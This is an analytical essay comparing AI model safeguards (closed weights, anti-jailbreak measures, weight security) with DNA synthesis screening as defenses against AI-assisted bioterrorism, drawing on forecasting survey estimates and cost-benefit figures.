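The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey that produced estimates for both kinds of defense. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people who had done well in forecasting tournaments about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

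| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the risk in one year |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points, and the AI and DNA safeguards remove 0.85 points of that increase, about 89 percent. The AI safeguards are mandatory closed weights for frontier models and measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The DNA safeguard is a law in major economies requiring providers to screen customers and orders.

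The institute's summary gives only a combined figure for the two kinds of safeguard, so readers cannot tell from it how much closed weights and screening each contribute. Even a separate estimate for the AI safeguards would be of little use in judging the value of better security at a laboratory, because requiring closed weights stops a developer from publishing a model but does not stop a thief from copying it.

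Separate figures would also depend on which safeguard came first. Suppose either one alone removes about 68 percent of the risk that AI adds, and the other then removes 68 percent of what remains. The first cuts the yearly risk by 0.64 points and the second by only 0.21, so the first appears three times as valuable even though the two are equally effective. A government should therefore expect less from good screening or closed weights if the other is already in place.

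Forecasters have little experience with events this rare, so their estimates deserve caution. Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters later lowered their estimates for 2028 slightly, after seeing the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The tournament forecasters had predicted those results better than the biosecurity and virology specialists. The group expected that if a repeat of the trial found AI making novices five times as successful, an outbreak would be about twice as likely.

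### Average returns and the next pound

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe estimate that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, mostly by avoiding economic damage, illness and death in a pandemic. IFP, which reports the estimate, gives the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years. If both figures use the same basis, the mandate would cost about £60 million a year and bring about £210 million a year in benefits.

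That is a good return, but it is an average over the whole program. Suppose the first £30 million of the yearly cost recruited only enough companies to produce £40 million in benefits, and the next £30 million produced the other £170 million. The average return would still be £3.50 per pound, but the first half would return £1.33 and the second half £5.67. Screening may well follow this pattern, because it protects little while only a few providers do it. The next pound would then be worth more to a country that could realistically reach high coverage than to one that was going to stop halfway.

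Weight security probably follows the opposite pattern. Many of the early steps take little effort, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and letting fewer people reach the weights. They also help against criminals and disgruntled employees, who are more likely than states to be the source of a leak to terrorists. Protection from the most capable states is much harder, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect it to take years of extreme focus. They also say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these people would badly damage the companies. A careless developer can therefore gain a lot from its next unit of effort, while a developer that already keeps out criminals may gain little against bioterrorism.

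Total spending is also a poor guide to what more spending would achieve. Nabi puts American federal spending on pandemic preparedness at about $20 billion in 2024, yet IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, and wants five times as many. If each cost $300,000 a year to employ, 200 more would cost $60 million, or 0.3 percent of the American preparedness budget. That sum would hardly be noticeable in vaccine development, but it could pay for most of the screening work that IFP thinks nobody is doing.

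The survey figures can also show how effective a biodefense must be to match weight security. If stolen weights are responsible for a fifth of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds in the influenza scenario, which is a guess, perfect weight security would lower the yearly risk by 0.19 points, from 1.25 to 1.06 percent. A biodefense that worked regardless of where the attacker got help would match this by preventing about 15 percent of human-caused epidemics. If stolen weights were responsible for two thirds of the added risk, the biodefense would have to prevent about half of these epidemics.

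The better use of effort is whichever of these reductions is easier to achieve. That depends heavily on the share of risk that comes from theft, which shrinks as open-weight models get closer to the frontier.

### What an AI company can buy in other countries

An AI company that wants to fund biodefense can pay for free screening software and customer checks in other countries. IFP cites a cost of $1.18 per customer for AI-assisted checks, so 100,000 checks would cost $118,000. Even without a subsidy, each check would add less than 2 percent to the cost of a typical order for gene-length DNA, which is $70 to $210.

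Private money has already helped build some of the institutions that governments will need. Philanthropic funding helped start the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which has classified more than 1.1 million sequences for use in screening. An AI company could fund similar work on benchtop synthesizers, or pay independent testers to check whether providers catch dangerous orders. It could also buy respirators for hospitals in poorer countries and equip laboratories there to sequence pathogens, which would protect people even if their governments passed no new laws.

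An AI company can refuse to buy DNA from suppliers that don't screen orders, and require the same of any researchers it funds. American grant rules have influenced at least one German provider in this way, but an AI company probably buys much less DNA than those grants pay for. Several large companies acting together might still influence suppliers that want their business.

Some spending could serve both strategies. IFP describes a shared credential that would let a researcher prove once that her work is legitimate, then use that proof with both DNA providers and AI platforms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI companies to make similar checks before giving virologists access to a model's more dangerous abilities. If DNA providers and AI companies shared one system, an AI company might notice a suspicious person before he ordered DNA.

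But a company can't make a foreign provider use software the company has paid for. Only a government can require screening, inspect providers' records and impose fines. A company can lobby for such a law, but this is slow and legislators may refuse. It also can't approve a vaccine, close a school or make a health ministry respond to a warning. It has no authority over other AI developers either. It can share what it learns about attempted thefts, but its own security budget doesn't protect weights that a rival leaves on a poorly protected server.
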